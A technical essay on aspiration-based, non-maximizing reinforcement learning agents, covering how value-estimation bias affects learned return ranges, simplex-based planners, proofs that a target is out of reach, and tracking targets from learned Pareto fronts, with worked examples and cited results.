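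Research on maximizing agents often treats the size of values as a nuisance. The method in *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average value in each state before it weights the actions, because raw values vary widely across states and environments. The subtraction leaves the weights unchanged. *RankQ* (2026) goes further and trains the value network to rank actions, using slightly perturbed, heavily perturbed and random actions for comparison. Both approaches make sense for a maximizer, but an aspiration agent needs the average value that the first method subtracts.

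### When the learned range is too wide

Noise alone tends to make the estimated range too wide. Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54σ on average, and the lowest is too low by the same amount, so the estimated range is about 3.1σ wide when its true width is zero. With two actions, each end is off by 0.56σ on average, and with a hundred, by 2.51σ.

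Bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. If four decisions remain, each with ten equally good actions and fresh noise, the ceiling is about 6.2σ too high and the floor about 6.2σ too low. An LRA agent mixes the two errors, so its bias per decision is (2λ − 1) · 1.54σ. This bias is zero at λ = 1/2 and largest for agents that maximize or minimize.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the upward bias of the maximum to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) notes that the bias is worst when all actions have equal values. If one action is clearly best, it usually still has the highest estimate despite the noise, and that estimate is unbiased. The paper also tests the effect by adding noise to the values in the update targets. The learned values settled above the optimal ones when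 the targets used a maximum, but the noise had little effect when they used an average over actions.

More data reduces the overestimate, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple bandit with k actions, the overestimate after n episodes is at least of the order of σ · √(k log k) / √n. With more actions, the agent has fewer episodes for each, so its estimates are noisier, and there are more chances for one of them to be too high. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

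Double Q-learning is the classic remedy for overestimation. It uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and another to evaluate it, so that an overestimate in the first set doesn't carry over into the value. But van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* that the method sometimes underestimates values instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found DQN "consistently and sometimes vastly overoptimistic" on Atari games, and introduced Double DQN, whose estimates came much closer to the true value of its policy.

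Double DQN did not remove all of the bias. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared the values Double DQN predicted with the returns it then achieved, and found overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games. The cause is that Double DQN's second set of estimates is an older copy of the first. They trained two sets instead. When the two sets shared most of the network, overestimation fell in 42 games, and the typical score was 31% above Double DQN's. With two fully separate networks, the agent often underestimated, and the gain in score was only 23%. A maximizer with more accurate values can therefore score lower, so a designer who chooses by score may pass over it.

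### When the learned range is too narrow

Low initial values have the opposite effect on the ceiling, as in Dumas's bandit. Their effect on the floor depends on the rewards. In the boat race, bad moves lose points, so the true floor is negative, and an estimate that starts near zero puts the floor too high and the ceiling too low. An agent's range may therefore be too narrow early in training and too wide later, when the values have grown but are still noisy.

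Designers also lower the ceiling on purpose. Clipped double Q-learning, which the economics survey describes as deliberately pessimistic, trains two networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. If both estimates are unbiased and have independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, the lower one is too low by 0.56σ on average. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) warns that agents of this type can underestimate, and that bootstrapping passes underestimates back just as it does overestimates. An aspiration agent that used the lower estimate for both bounds would lower its floor too. To be cautious at both ends, it would have to use the lower estimate for the ceiling and the higher one for the floor.

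Pessimism is even stronger in offline learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't try actions missing from the data. Conservative Q-learning pushes down the values of the actions its policy would choose, relative to those in the data. *RankQ* describes this pessimism as unbounded, and explains that a later variant, Cal-QL, stops lowering a value once it reaches that of a reference policy. This helps an aspiration agent somewhat, since the reference policy's return is achievable, but the value may still be far below the highest achievable return.

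*Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) limits pessimism to the early phase of training. It caps the value of the next state at a "good enough" level, set by the returns achieved so far plus a margin, and later switches to ordinary maximization. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, none of its runs failed badly, while half of DQN's did. On Acrobot, where rewards are sparse, it got the minimum score of −500 in every run, while DQN averaged −80. A cap based on past returns can exclude returns the agent has not yet discovered. Çiftçi attributes the Acrobot result to the cap discouraging the exploration needed to find rare rewards.

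A range can also shrink without deliberate pessimism. *Start Classifying* (2026) studies networks that predict whether a language model's unfinished answer will be correct. Compared with the success rate over 256 continuations of each answer, a network trained with the usual squared error overestimated the chances of answers likely to fail and underestimated those of answers likely to succeed. A network that treated the prediction as classification had almost no bias at either end. These networks estimate the value of one policy, not the lowest and highest achievable returns, but an agent that built its range from estimates with the first network's bias would treat extreme returns as harder to reach than they are.

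Other work tries to correct the size of the values directly. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes several methods that combine many value functions to control the bias, including one that adapts their number during training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects the values after training. It groups state-action pairs by predicted value and uses held-out data to fit a map from predicted to corrected values. One version never reverses the order of two values, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action would behave almost the same. In a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this version reduced the calibration error to 77–79% of its original size.

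### An agent that produces the score it is told to

The later result closest to Dumas's comes from Google DeepMind, where Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues built a DQN-type agent called DηN that takes the desired return as an input (*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, 2025). The network also receives a running total called the stock, which starts at minus the target and increases with every reward. The stock is the negative of the aspiration under the subtraction rule. For each action, the network predicts the whole distribution of future returns given the state and the stock, and the agent takes the action that minimizes the expected distance between the final total and the target.

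Under DηN's goal, unlike an aspiration agent's, surpluses and shortfalls don't cancel. In Dumas's two-branch example, a perfect DηN would also average 12.5, since it can't avoid the return of 15 on one branch and gains nothing by missing the return of 10 on the other.

On a 4 × 4 grid with positive and negative rewards, DηN came close to its targets. It averaged 6.95 when asked for 7, 3.00 when asked for 3, and −7.87 when asked for −8. The researchers then asked for returns the agent had just produced, and it reproduced them to within about 0.03. So discounting probably caused the larger misses by making the requested totals impossible to hit exactly.

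The video game Pong was harder. In games of 25 seconds, the average score difference was within 0.25 of the target for six targets between −4 and 2, but it reached only 2.26 when the target was 4. The paper attributes this to a lack of training data with returns that high. Training already required what the paper calls stock editing, which relabels recorded play as if the agent had been pursuing a different target. Training without it did not reproduce the results.

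Another grid experiment shows what estimation errors do when the target is a minimum. The agent had to finish quickly, with a penalty for ending below a required return. It stayed too long and collected too much. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that small, pessimistic errors in the predicted shortfall were to blame, because the penalty multiplied them by 50. They raised the multiplier to 500, which should hardly matter to an agent with exact estimates, and the surplus grew:

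| Required return | Average return, penalty × 50 | Average return, penalty × 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.62 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.73 |

*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) uses an aspiration level to decide how much a deep Q-learner should explore, not as a return the agent tries to hit. Once the agent reaches the level, it explores less and keeps taking the highest-valued action, so the return may end up well above it.

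Heitzig's group has since moved towards planning. *AISC project SatisfIA*, a project plan for the AI Safety Camp research program, proposed further learning algorithms and tests in gridworlds. But the group's summary, *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, leaves out learning, and Dima and colleagues mention only in a footnote that their algorithm could be adapted to it. A planner with a correct model avoids a Q-learner's noise and low starting values, but it still has to approximate the achievable set when it tracks several quantities.

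## A planner that approximates the achievable set by simplices

With several quantities, the achievable set is a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, so a planner can't just calculate one floor and one ceiling. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking...*, point out that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Dima and colleagues' planner therefore tracks a few policies and works inside the shape they span, instead of computing the whole polytope. Its running time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions and polynomially with the number of quantities.

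### Reference policies and a single step

For d quantities, the planner starts from d + 1 reference policies. For each policy i, it calculates the vector of expected returns from every state s, Vᵢ(s), and after every action a in that state, Qᵢ(s, a). The vectors Vᵢ(s) are the corners of the state's reference simplex, which is a triangle when there are two quantities. Each action also has a reference simplex, with corners Qᵢ(s, a).

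If the corner values are exact, every point in the simplex is achievable, because the agent could reach it by choosing one reference policy at random at the start. The planner uses the simplex to find behavior less extreme than following one randomly chosen reference policy.

Suppose an agent has two hours in an orchard. Each hour it picks a kilo of apples, picks a kilo of pears, or rests. Its reference policies are to rest for both hours, pick only apples, or pick only pears, so the reference triangle has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The target is 0.75 kilos of each fruit.

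If the agent rests in the first hour, the reference policies have one hour left, and the triangle for resting has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle for apples is the same triangle shifted one kilo in the apple direction, and the triangle for pears is shifted one kilo in the pear direction. None of the three contains the target. The planner therefore draws a line from the target to each corner of the large triangle, and for each line it picks an action whose triangle the line meets. The point where the line first enters that triangle becomes the action aspiration.

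| First-hour action | Corner it leads towards | Action aspiration | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1/6 |
| Pick apples | (2, 0) | (1, 0.6) | 5/12 |
| Pick pears | (0, 2) | (0.6, 1) | 5/12 |

With these probabilities, the action aspirations average to (0.75, 0.75). Such a mixture always exists, for two reasons. Every line meets at least one action's simplex, because the simplex of the action that a reference policy takes in s has Vᵢ(s) as a corner. And since the target lies between the corners, moves towards different corners can cancel out.

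The planner adds one more candidate, which it may choose freely from all actions, for example using a safety criterion. It then uses a linear program to find the probabilities that give this candidate as much weight as the others can balance. In the orchard, even if the criterion favors resting, the agent rests in the first hour with a probability of only one in six, because the other two action aspirations can't balance more.

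The update after the action extends the rescaling rule to several quantities. The planner writes the action aspiration as a weighted average of the action's corners and applies the same weights to the corners of the next state:

x = Σ λᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a),  x′ = Σ λᵢ · Vᵢ(s′)

After an hour of picking apples, the aspiration (1, 0.6) is a mix of 40% of the corner (1, 0) and 60% of the corner (1, 1). The new aspiration is therefore the same mix of (0, 0) and (0, 1), which is (0, 0.6). In the second hour the agent picks pears with probability 0.6 and otherwise rests.

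### Shifting and shrinking a set

The planner usually starts from a convex set of acceptable returns instead of a single point. It takes the average of the set's corners as the center and describes the set's shape relative to that center. For each candidate action, it slides copies of the set, no larger than the original, towards the relevant corner and looks for the largest one that fits in the action's simplex. It then looks for the shortest slide that makes a copy of that size fit. The linear program now requires the weighted average of these copies to lie inside the current set. After the action, the center moves by the formula above, and the copy around it shrinks again if it doesn't fit in the next state's simplex.

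An earlier sketch from the same project, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, stretched the whole acceptable set linearly from one simplex to the next. This works for intervals but can fail in two dimensions. Suppose an action has a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the acceptable set is the square in which both quantities lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The action has no immediate return and leads to one of two equally likely states. The corners are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in the first state, and (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1) in the second. Stretching maps the acceptable points (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6) in the first state and (0.4, 0.4) to (0.8, 0) in the second. An agent that aims for these two points averages (0.5, 0.3), which is above the 0.4 limit for the first quantity. If the planner instead moves the square to its new centers, (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0), without changing its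 shape, every average of a point from one square and a point from the other lies within the original square.

The planner may shrink the set on purpose, even though this gives up some of the tolerance the user allowed. Smaller copies fit together inside the current set in more ways, so the free candidate can get a higher probability. Dima and colleagues suggest limiting the size of a copy to a factor of (1 − 1/T)^(1/d) when T steps remain. The volume of the set then falls linearly, so in a ten-step episode half of it is left after five steps and only a point remains at the end. They show one run on a 5 × 5 grid with two quantities in which the final return lay inside the original set, though this isn't guaranteed for single runs.

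The paper's supplement also describes clipping, which keeps the part of the moved set that lies inside the simplex. Clipping preserves more of the set, but each step can add up to d + 1 new faces, and the number of corners may become very large.

### What the simplex leaves out

A robot makes one shopping trip and can bring home nothing, a basket of apples, a basket of pears, or both. It can achieve any point in the unit square by choosing randomly among these options. If its reference policies are to bring nothing, only apples and only pears, they form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which covers half of the square. The target (0.8, 0.8) is achievable but lies outside the triangle. If the robot clips this target to the nearest point in the triangle, (0.5, 0.5), it brings home only apples half the time and only pears the other half.

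The robot is right about what each of its three policies brings, so it gets exactly the (0.5, 0.5) it aims for. Its only error is leaving out the policy of buying both. In the harvest example, by contrast, the agent underestimated its daily capacity, worked at full effort and collected twice its target. An inner estimate with exact corners can make an agent settle for too little, but it doesn't make the agent overshoot its aspiration on average.

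The simplex omits much more of the achievable set as the number of quantities grows. The corresponding simplex at one corner of a d-dimensional cube fills 1/d! of the cube, which is a sixth for three quantities, 1/120 for five and less than a millionth for ten. Other choices of corners can fill more in three dimensions, where a regular tetrahedron fills a third of the cube, but no triangle covers more than half of a square. These fractions overstate the practical problem, since the simplex only has to contain the target. Replacing (0, 0) with (1, 1) leaves the area of the robot's triangle unchanged, but the new triangle contains (0.8, 0.8).

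The simplices of later states can restrict the agent for longer. If all reference policies do the same thing from some state onwards, that state's simplex is a single point, however many other options the agent has there. The agent can still fulfill its aspiration on average, but it can no longer choose how.

### Searching for better reference policies

Dima and colleagues pick an achievable target point x, then search for policies whose returns surround it. The search starts in a random direction. It builds a policy backwards from the end of the episode, choosing in each state the action whose expected future return points most nearly in that direction from x. For later states, it scales x down to the share of the episode that remains. The policy's expected return from the start is the first potential corner of the simplex. The next direction is the average of the directions from the corners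 found so far to x, so the search turns towards the side where corners are missing. The search ends when x lies between the corners, and a linear program then selects d + 1 of them.

On the shopping trip with target (0.8, 0.8), suppose the first policy brings only apples. The search then finds a policy that brings both fruits, followed by one that brings only pears. The returns of these three policies form a triangle that contains the target.

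The researchers could not prove a bound on how many policies the search needs. They conjecture that the average number grows in proportion to d, because it would be exactly 2d + 1 if the corners lay in uniformly random directions around x. In 1,000 simulations for each d from one to eight, the average stayed below 2d + 1. But every simulation used a target of 5 in each quantity, in ten-step environments where each step brought a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent acting at random would get about 5, so these targets were probably far from the edge of the achievable set. Near the edge, most policies lie on one side of the target, so the search may take much longer.

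If the target is unachievable, the search can't succeed, since no mixture of policies produces it. With two quantities, and under the random-directions assumption, 20 attempts would all fail for an achievable target only about once in 26,000 cases. But the assumption is least plausible for targets near the edge of the achievable set, which are the ones whose achievability is in doubt. A policy that falls short in some direction doesn't prove that the target is unachievable either. The search maximizes an angle step by step, and angles don't add up over an episode the way returns do, so another policy may get further in the same direction.

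### Proving that a target is out of reach

To prove a target unachievable, the planner needs a direction (a list of weights w, one for each quantity) in which even the best policy's weighted sum is below that of every acceptable point. Ordinary backward induction can find that policy, because the weighted sum is a single quantity. Such a direction always exists when the set of acceptable returns is closed and bounded and doesn't meet the achievable set, because both sets are convex.

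The algorithm of Forejt and colleagues uses this test. Their two policies achieve the probability pairs (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). To prove that (0.4, 0.7) is out of reach, the algorithm gives both probabilities a weight of one half. The best policy then scores 0.5 and the requirement scores 0.55, so no policy can meet it. The requirement (0.2, 0.7) scores only 0.45, so these weights don't show whether it is achievable. The algorithm tries different weights, finds the other policy, and stops because a mixture of the two policies meets the requirement. An aspiration set can also put an upper limit on a quantity, and then some of the weights have to be negative.

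This search always ends, because each unsuccessful round finds a face of the achievable set that no earlier round had touched. There may be exponentially many faces, but Forejt and colleagues needed only two to eight policies on their benchmarks to maximize one objective under limits on the others.

Su and colleagues keep an inner estimate of the achievable set, spanned by the policies found so far, and an outer estimate, bounded by the directions tried so far. The algorithm reports that the task is infeasible as soon as no point in the outer estimate satisfies the hard constraints. Otherwise it returns a mixture of policies that satisfies them and comes as close as possible, within a chosen tolerance, to meeting a list of soft goals. They prove that the algorithm always ends with the right answer, but their software stops after 200 rounds, and 7 of the 64 benchmark runs reached this limit.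 On one model, the GPU version reached it while the CPU version needed only 21 rounds. A run that stops at the limit is inconclusive, like an unfinished search for reference policies.

An aspiration planner could start with a search of this kind. If the search succeeds, it finds policies with an acceptable mixture, and at most d + 1 of them are needed as corners of a simplex. The planner would then not have to assume that its target is achievable, although the search might take a long time.

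Software can also get the answer wrong. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, had their tool output a certificate that a separate program can verify in exact arithmetic. Their certificates concern the probabilities of events, such as serving every request. When the answer is no, the certificate is largely a by-product of the search, while a yes requires some extra computation. For expected returns, a certificate could consist of the weights w and an upper bound U(s) for every state, with U = 0 at the end of the episode and

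U(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ w · r(s, a, s′) + U(s′) ]

for every action. By backward induction, no policy can score more than U(s₀) from the starting state s₀. The checker only has to confirm one inequality per state and action, and that every acceptable point scores more than U(s₀). It doesn't need to know how the planner found the bounds.

A learning agent can't be as certain as a planner about which returns are achievable. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) presents ApproPO, an algorithm that trains an agent to bring a vector of expected measurements into a convex target set. In each round, ApproPO chooses a direction in which the policies so far miss the set, and an ordinary reinforcement learner trains a policy for that direction. The final agent picks one of the trained policies at random at the start of each episode. The theoretical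 version reports that the target is infeasible only if a policy falls short by more than ε₀ + ε₁, where ε₀ allows for imperfect training and ε₁ for errors in measuring what the policy achieves. Without this margin, the algorithm could report a feasible target as infeasible because a policy was badly trained.

In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop if training goes on for too long without success, and call the problem "empirically infeasible". They distinguish this from actual infeasibility, and rightly, because a better learner might have succeeded. More rounds help only up to a point. After T rounds, the distance from an achievable target set is at most

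c/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

where c depends mainly on the size of the measurements. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, and the other two terms don't shrink at all. The advantage of the method is that it copes with many quantities. In one experiment the direction had 66 components, for which the simplex planner would need 67 reference policies, and the agent still learned to keep the chance of hitting a rock below its limit after about 8,000 steps in a small gridworld.

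### When the corners are learned

Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could also estimate the corners, for example with expected SARSA. This method updates each value towards the average over the policy's next actions instead of the maximum, so it avoids one cause of overestimation in Q-learning. The estimates will still contain errors, and we can calculate exactly how these affect the final return.

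Let V̂ᵢ and Q̂ᵢ be the learned corner values. The Bellman residual of corner i is the difference between what an action leads to, according to the learned value of the next state, and what the learned action value promised:

δᵢ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V̂ᵢ(s′) ] − Q̂ᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the agent takes action a with the aspiration A(s, a) = Σ λᵢ · Q̂ᵢ(s, a). The next aspiration uses the same weights, so the expected gain plus the expected next aspiration is

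Σ λᵢ · [ Q̂ᵢ(s, a) + δᵢ(s, a) ] = A(s, a) + Σ λᵢ · δᵢ(s, a)

At each step, then, the sum of what the agent has received and what it still aims for drifts by a weighted average of the residuals. The choice of action adds no further drift, because the action aspirations average to the current aspiration. At the end of the episode the remaining aspiration is zero, and adding up the steps gives

expected return − initial aspiration = E[ Σₜ Σᵢ λᵢ,ₜ · δᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

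The weights are never negative and add up to one, so an episode of T steps misses the target by at most T times the length of the largest residual. If the agent starts from a set of acceptable returns, its expected return falls outside that set by at most the same amount.

We can check this against the harvest example. The agent that expected 8 apples a day instead of 4 worked at 25% effort, so each day it harvested one apple fewer than both of its corner values implied. The drift over four days was therefore −4, and the agent ended with 4 apples instead of the 8 it aimed for.

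The formula holds under three conditions. First, the agent never clips. The harvest agent that expected only 1.5 apples a day clipped its target from 8 to 6 before it began, then drifted by 2.5 apples a day. Its final 16 is therefore the clipped target of 6 plus a total drift of 10, whereas the formula would have added the drift to 8. Second, the learned values are consistent, meaning that V̂ᵢ(s) equals Q̂ᵢ(s, a) for the action a that reference policy i takes in s. Otherwise the simplex of a state may not match those of its actions, and there may be no mixture of actions that averages to the aspiration. Third, the learned values are zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent finishes with an aspiration it has no time left to fulfill, which adds to the miss.

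In a 100-step episode with residuals of at most 0.01, the bound on the agent's miss is 1, the full width of the unit square. The miss gets that large only if the residuals all point the same way. Residuals of opposite signs cancel, which can make the bound very loose. A large error in the values doesn't always mean a large drift either. If every corner is 0.3 too high in every state before the end, the residuals are zero until the last step, and the expected return is only 0.3 too low.

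Only the residuals at the states and actions the agent encounters matter. Training may have made the residuals small along the paths of the reference policies, but the planner can leave those paths because it mixes actions and can add a free candidate that no reference policy would take. Dumas suspected a similar gap in his empty grid, where the two agents that provided the bounds had explored different parts of the room. Choosing one reference policy at the start and following it throughout would keep the agent on paths covered in training, but it would also bring back the extreme outcomes that the planner was designed to avoid.

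Su and colleagues provide a rare comparison of planned and measured values. They studied a simulated car that switches from a neural network to simpler controllers when its observations arrive late. They estimated the transition probabilities from simulations, and asked for a set of limits that turned out to be unachievable. The algorithm then computed the nearest achievable point, and they ran the corresponding mixture of switching rules in the simulator:

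| Quantity | Limit | Planned | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision below 14.5 seconds | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Headway below 4.0 seconds | 22.0% | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| Leaving the lane | 16.9% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The drift was small, but they tested the car in the same simulator that the model came from. They also changed the transition probabilities by up to 15% and recomputed the plan. The median hardly moved, though results varied more with larger changes. This indicates that the plan is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that a car following it in a changed environment would get the planned values.

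Learning the corners also removes the guarantee that the estimate lies inside the true set, because that guarantee depends on each corner being the actual return of some policy. Useful corners tend to lie on the edge of the achievable set, where even a small error can push them outside it. On the shopping trip, a noisy estimate of the corner (1, 1) stays inside the square only if neither coordinate is overestimated. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 1/4, or 1/2^d with d quantities.

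Suppose the robot values the trip with both baskets at (1.1, 1.1) and is right about the other two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its triangle now contains (1.05, 1.05), which no policy can achieve, but still leaves out (0.1, 0.1), which is easy to achieve. For the target (0.8, 0.8), it brings both baskets with probability 0.5 and each basket alone with probability 0.25, and its average return is (0.75, 0.75). The drift formula gives the same shortfall of 0.05 in each coordinate, half of the 0.1 overestimate. The overestimate also keeps the robot from proving that (1.05, 1.05) is out of reach. With equal weights, the target scores 1.05 and the best policy scores only 1, but the robot believes that this policy scores 1.1.

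## Following a target chosen from a learned Pareto front

The simplex planner needs someone to give it a target. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, users often choose one from a Pareto front that the agent has learned. The Pareto front is the set of achievable return vectors that no policy can improve in one quantity without a loss in another. If a robot can bring home (7, 0), (2, 5) or (2, 4) kilos of apples and pears, (2, 4) is not on the front, because (2, 5) has the same amount of apples and more pears. The definition relies on more of every quantity being better, which an aspiration agent does not assume.

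A target on the front has no slack in the direction of "more", so even a small overestimate puts it out of reach.

Much of this research also restricts agents to deterministic policies because, as Van Moffaert and Nowé note in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014), a random mixture of policies can have a good average return but be unacceptable in a single case, such as one patient's treatment. Without randomization, the front can consist of separate points, and the agent can't fill the gaps between them by mixing policies.

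### Pareto Q-learning

Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, learns a set of return vectors for every action. It stores the average immediate reward R(s, a) separately from N(s, a), the set of undominated vectors found so far in the next state. Adding R(s, a) to each vector in N(s, a) gives the agent's estimate of the returns it can get by starting with action a. If the agent stored only the sums, it could not tell which sum to update with which vector, because vectors enter and leave the next state's set during learning.

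After training, the user picks a vector from the start state's sets, and the agent tracks it. In the paper's example, the user picks (2.2, 0.4). The agent takes the action this vector belongs to, subtracts that action's average immediate reward of (0.2, 0), and looks for (2.0, 0.4) in the next state, where one action has exactly that vector. When the sets haven't converged or transitions are random, there may be no exact match. The agent then takes the action whose vector has the smallest Manhattan distance to the target, which is the sum of the absolute differences across objectives.

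Tracking resembles the subtraction rule but behaves more like rescaling. The agent subtracts the average reward, so an unusually high or low reward doesn't change its next target. After an inexact match, it adopts the stored vector as its new target and doesn't try to make up the difference later. If transitions are deterministic and the average rewards are correct, the agent misses its original target by the sum of the mismatches along the way.

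Van Moffaert and Nowé tested tracking in a grid where 5% of moves went in a random direction. Over repeated runs for one chosen vector, the average return approached that vector. A random move only takes the agent to a neighboring cell with similar prospects, which probably makes tracking easier. They argue that the learned sets converge but give no formal proof.

### Choosing a vector that no policy attains

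Suppose a robot collects fruit in two steps. In the morning it walks down a lane to an orchard and picks up 1 kilo of apples on the way. In the afternoon it chooses one of three rows. On its first visit to the mixed row, it had an unusually good day and collected (4, 4). It then walked down the lane once more and stored that vector among the lane's possible future returns. Since then it has always reached the orchard by another road, which has no fruit, and its average for the mixed row has fallen to the true value of (2, 1). The lane's stored set still contains (4, 4), because Pareto Q-learning updates that set only when the robot takes the lane.

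| Afternoon choice | Stored for the lane | True return | Distance from (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple row | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Pear row | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | 4 |
| Mixed row | (4, 4) | (2, 1) | 5 |

Once the kilo from the lane is added, the menu lists (7, 0), (2, 5) and (5, 4). The user wants a balanced basket and picks (5, 4). The robot takes the lane, subtracts the (1, 0) collected there, and looks for (4, 4) in the orchard. No row yields that any more, so the robot takes the nearest match, the pear row, and comes home with (2, 5).

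The robot has brought 3 kilos too few apples and 1 kilo too many pears. No policy could have brought more pears, although maximizing pears was not the robot's goal. A robot that could randomize would do better by choosing the apple row with probability 0.4 and the pear row otherwise. It would average (4, 3), one kilo short of the target for each fruit.

The result also depends on the units. If the robot counted individual apples, at six to the kilo, but still weighed the pears, the mixed row would be the nearest match and the robot would end with 3 kilos of apples and 1 of pears.

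An overestimate can also hide achievable vectors from the user. Suppose a fourth row reliably gives (3, 3). The false (4, 4) dominates it, so the user never sees the achievable total of (4, 3). The robot would still find this row in the afternoon, only 2 away from its target. The damage from a false vector therefore depends on whether the true set contains a vector close to it.

Old estimates, such as the one for the lane, can persist for a long time. Van Moffaert and Nowé found that under two of their three criteria for choosing actions during training, the agent favored some parts of the front so strongly that it stopped updating other estimates.

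Noise has a similar effect even when every estimate is up to date, because overestimated options are more likely to appear on the front, just as they are more likely to be the maximum in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose ten options have the same true returns as each other in two quantities, and all estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, about three options appear on the estimated front, and their estimates are about 0.67σ too high in each quantity. If the user picks the option with the largest sum, the average overestimate is 1.09σ per quantity.

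*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) shows how strongly noise can affect the choice of policy in Space Traders, a small task where the agent has to reach a threshold in its first objective. With a constant learning rate, the agent kept changing which policy it judged best. It often favored one that missed the threshold, and sometimes the least desirable policy of all. Gradually lowering the learning rate and having the agent choose among whole policies together solved the problem.

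### Random transitions make exact sets hard to follow

An agent can miss its target even when every vector in its sets is achievable. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent aims for (5, 5). Its first action brings no reward and leads to one of two states with equal probability. The first state offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), and the second offers (0, 10) or (4, 4). The agent reaches its target on average if it takes (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second. But if it still looks for the vector nearest to (5, 5) after the first action, it chooses (4, 4) in either state.

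The right choice in one state thus depends on what the agent would have done in the other. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) identifies this as a basic conflict with Q-learning, which assumes that the current state contains all the information needed to choose the best action.

To follow a vector correctly, the agent has to pick one vector for each possible next state so that their weighted average, plus the expected reward, equals the current target. With two actions and ten vectors per action, there are 160,000 combinations for four possible next states and 1.28 billion for seven. The simplex planner avoids this search because each corner belongs to a reference policy, which determines which vectors to combine.

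Roijers and colleagues compared two ways of finding a good combination of next-state vectors. The first is a local search that starts from a random combination and changes one vector at a time, as long as this reduces the error. The second is a small neural network that learns to reproduce the planner's choices, using a record of which next-state vectors the planner combined into each vector as it built its sets. The sets came from planning with a known model, so the experiments test errors in following a front but not in learning one.

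They generated two random problems, chose one vector in each, and averaged the returns over 200 runs. The table gives the largest shortfall in either quantity, with the computing time per run in brackets.

| Method | 10 states, 4 possible next states | 20 states, 7 possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.05 (0.1 s) | 0.04 (0.1 s) |
| One local search per step | 0.23 (5.7 s) | 0.40 (4.2 s) |
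| Ten local searches per step | 0.00 (15.2 s) | 0.32 (7.1 s) |

The network was fast and fairly accurate in both problems. Repeated local search worked perfectly in the first, but in the second it did much worse than the network, even with 25 searches per step. These results are weak evidence for a general ranking, since they cover only two problems with one target each.

The measure also ignores surpluses, so an agent that exceeds the chosen vector in both quantities has a shortfall of zero even though it missed its target. This could happen because the planner's vectors were underestimates. All rewards were positive, and the planner started from zero and stopped after a finite number of rounds. Ignoring surpluses makes sense for users who always want more, but an aspiration agent would need a measure that counts them too. Roijers and colleagues expected their approach to work with learned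 sets as well, but had not tested this.

### When a failed search removes reachable targets

A search for the front can also miss achievable return vectors. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which builds the front by giving a solver, such as a reinforcement learner, one problem at a time.

IPRO begins with policies that each maximize one quantity. Their returns are the first entries on the front, and help define a box that contains all the others. IPRO then picks a point in the box, called a referent, and uses the solver to search for a policy whose return beats it in every quantity. If the solver finds one, IPRO adds its return to the front. It then discards every point that this return dominates, and every point that beats this return in every quantity, since a correct solver would have found that point instead.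 If the solver finds nothing, IPRO discards every point that beats the referent in every quantity.

With a perfect solver and a tolerance τ set by the user, IPRO ends with a front that contains, for every truly Pareto-optimal vector, a vector within τ of it in each quantity. If each side of the box is k steps of length τ, IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ solver calls for d quantities. For k = 10, the limit is 19 calls with two quantities, 271 with three and 3,439 with four.

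The tolerance τ lets the solver ignore small improvements. Röpke's dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), notes that the search may miss optimal points within the resulting gap. But the guarantee assumes that the solver meets its definition exactly, so τ does not limit the error when the solver fails to find a policy it should have found.

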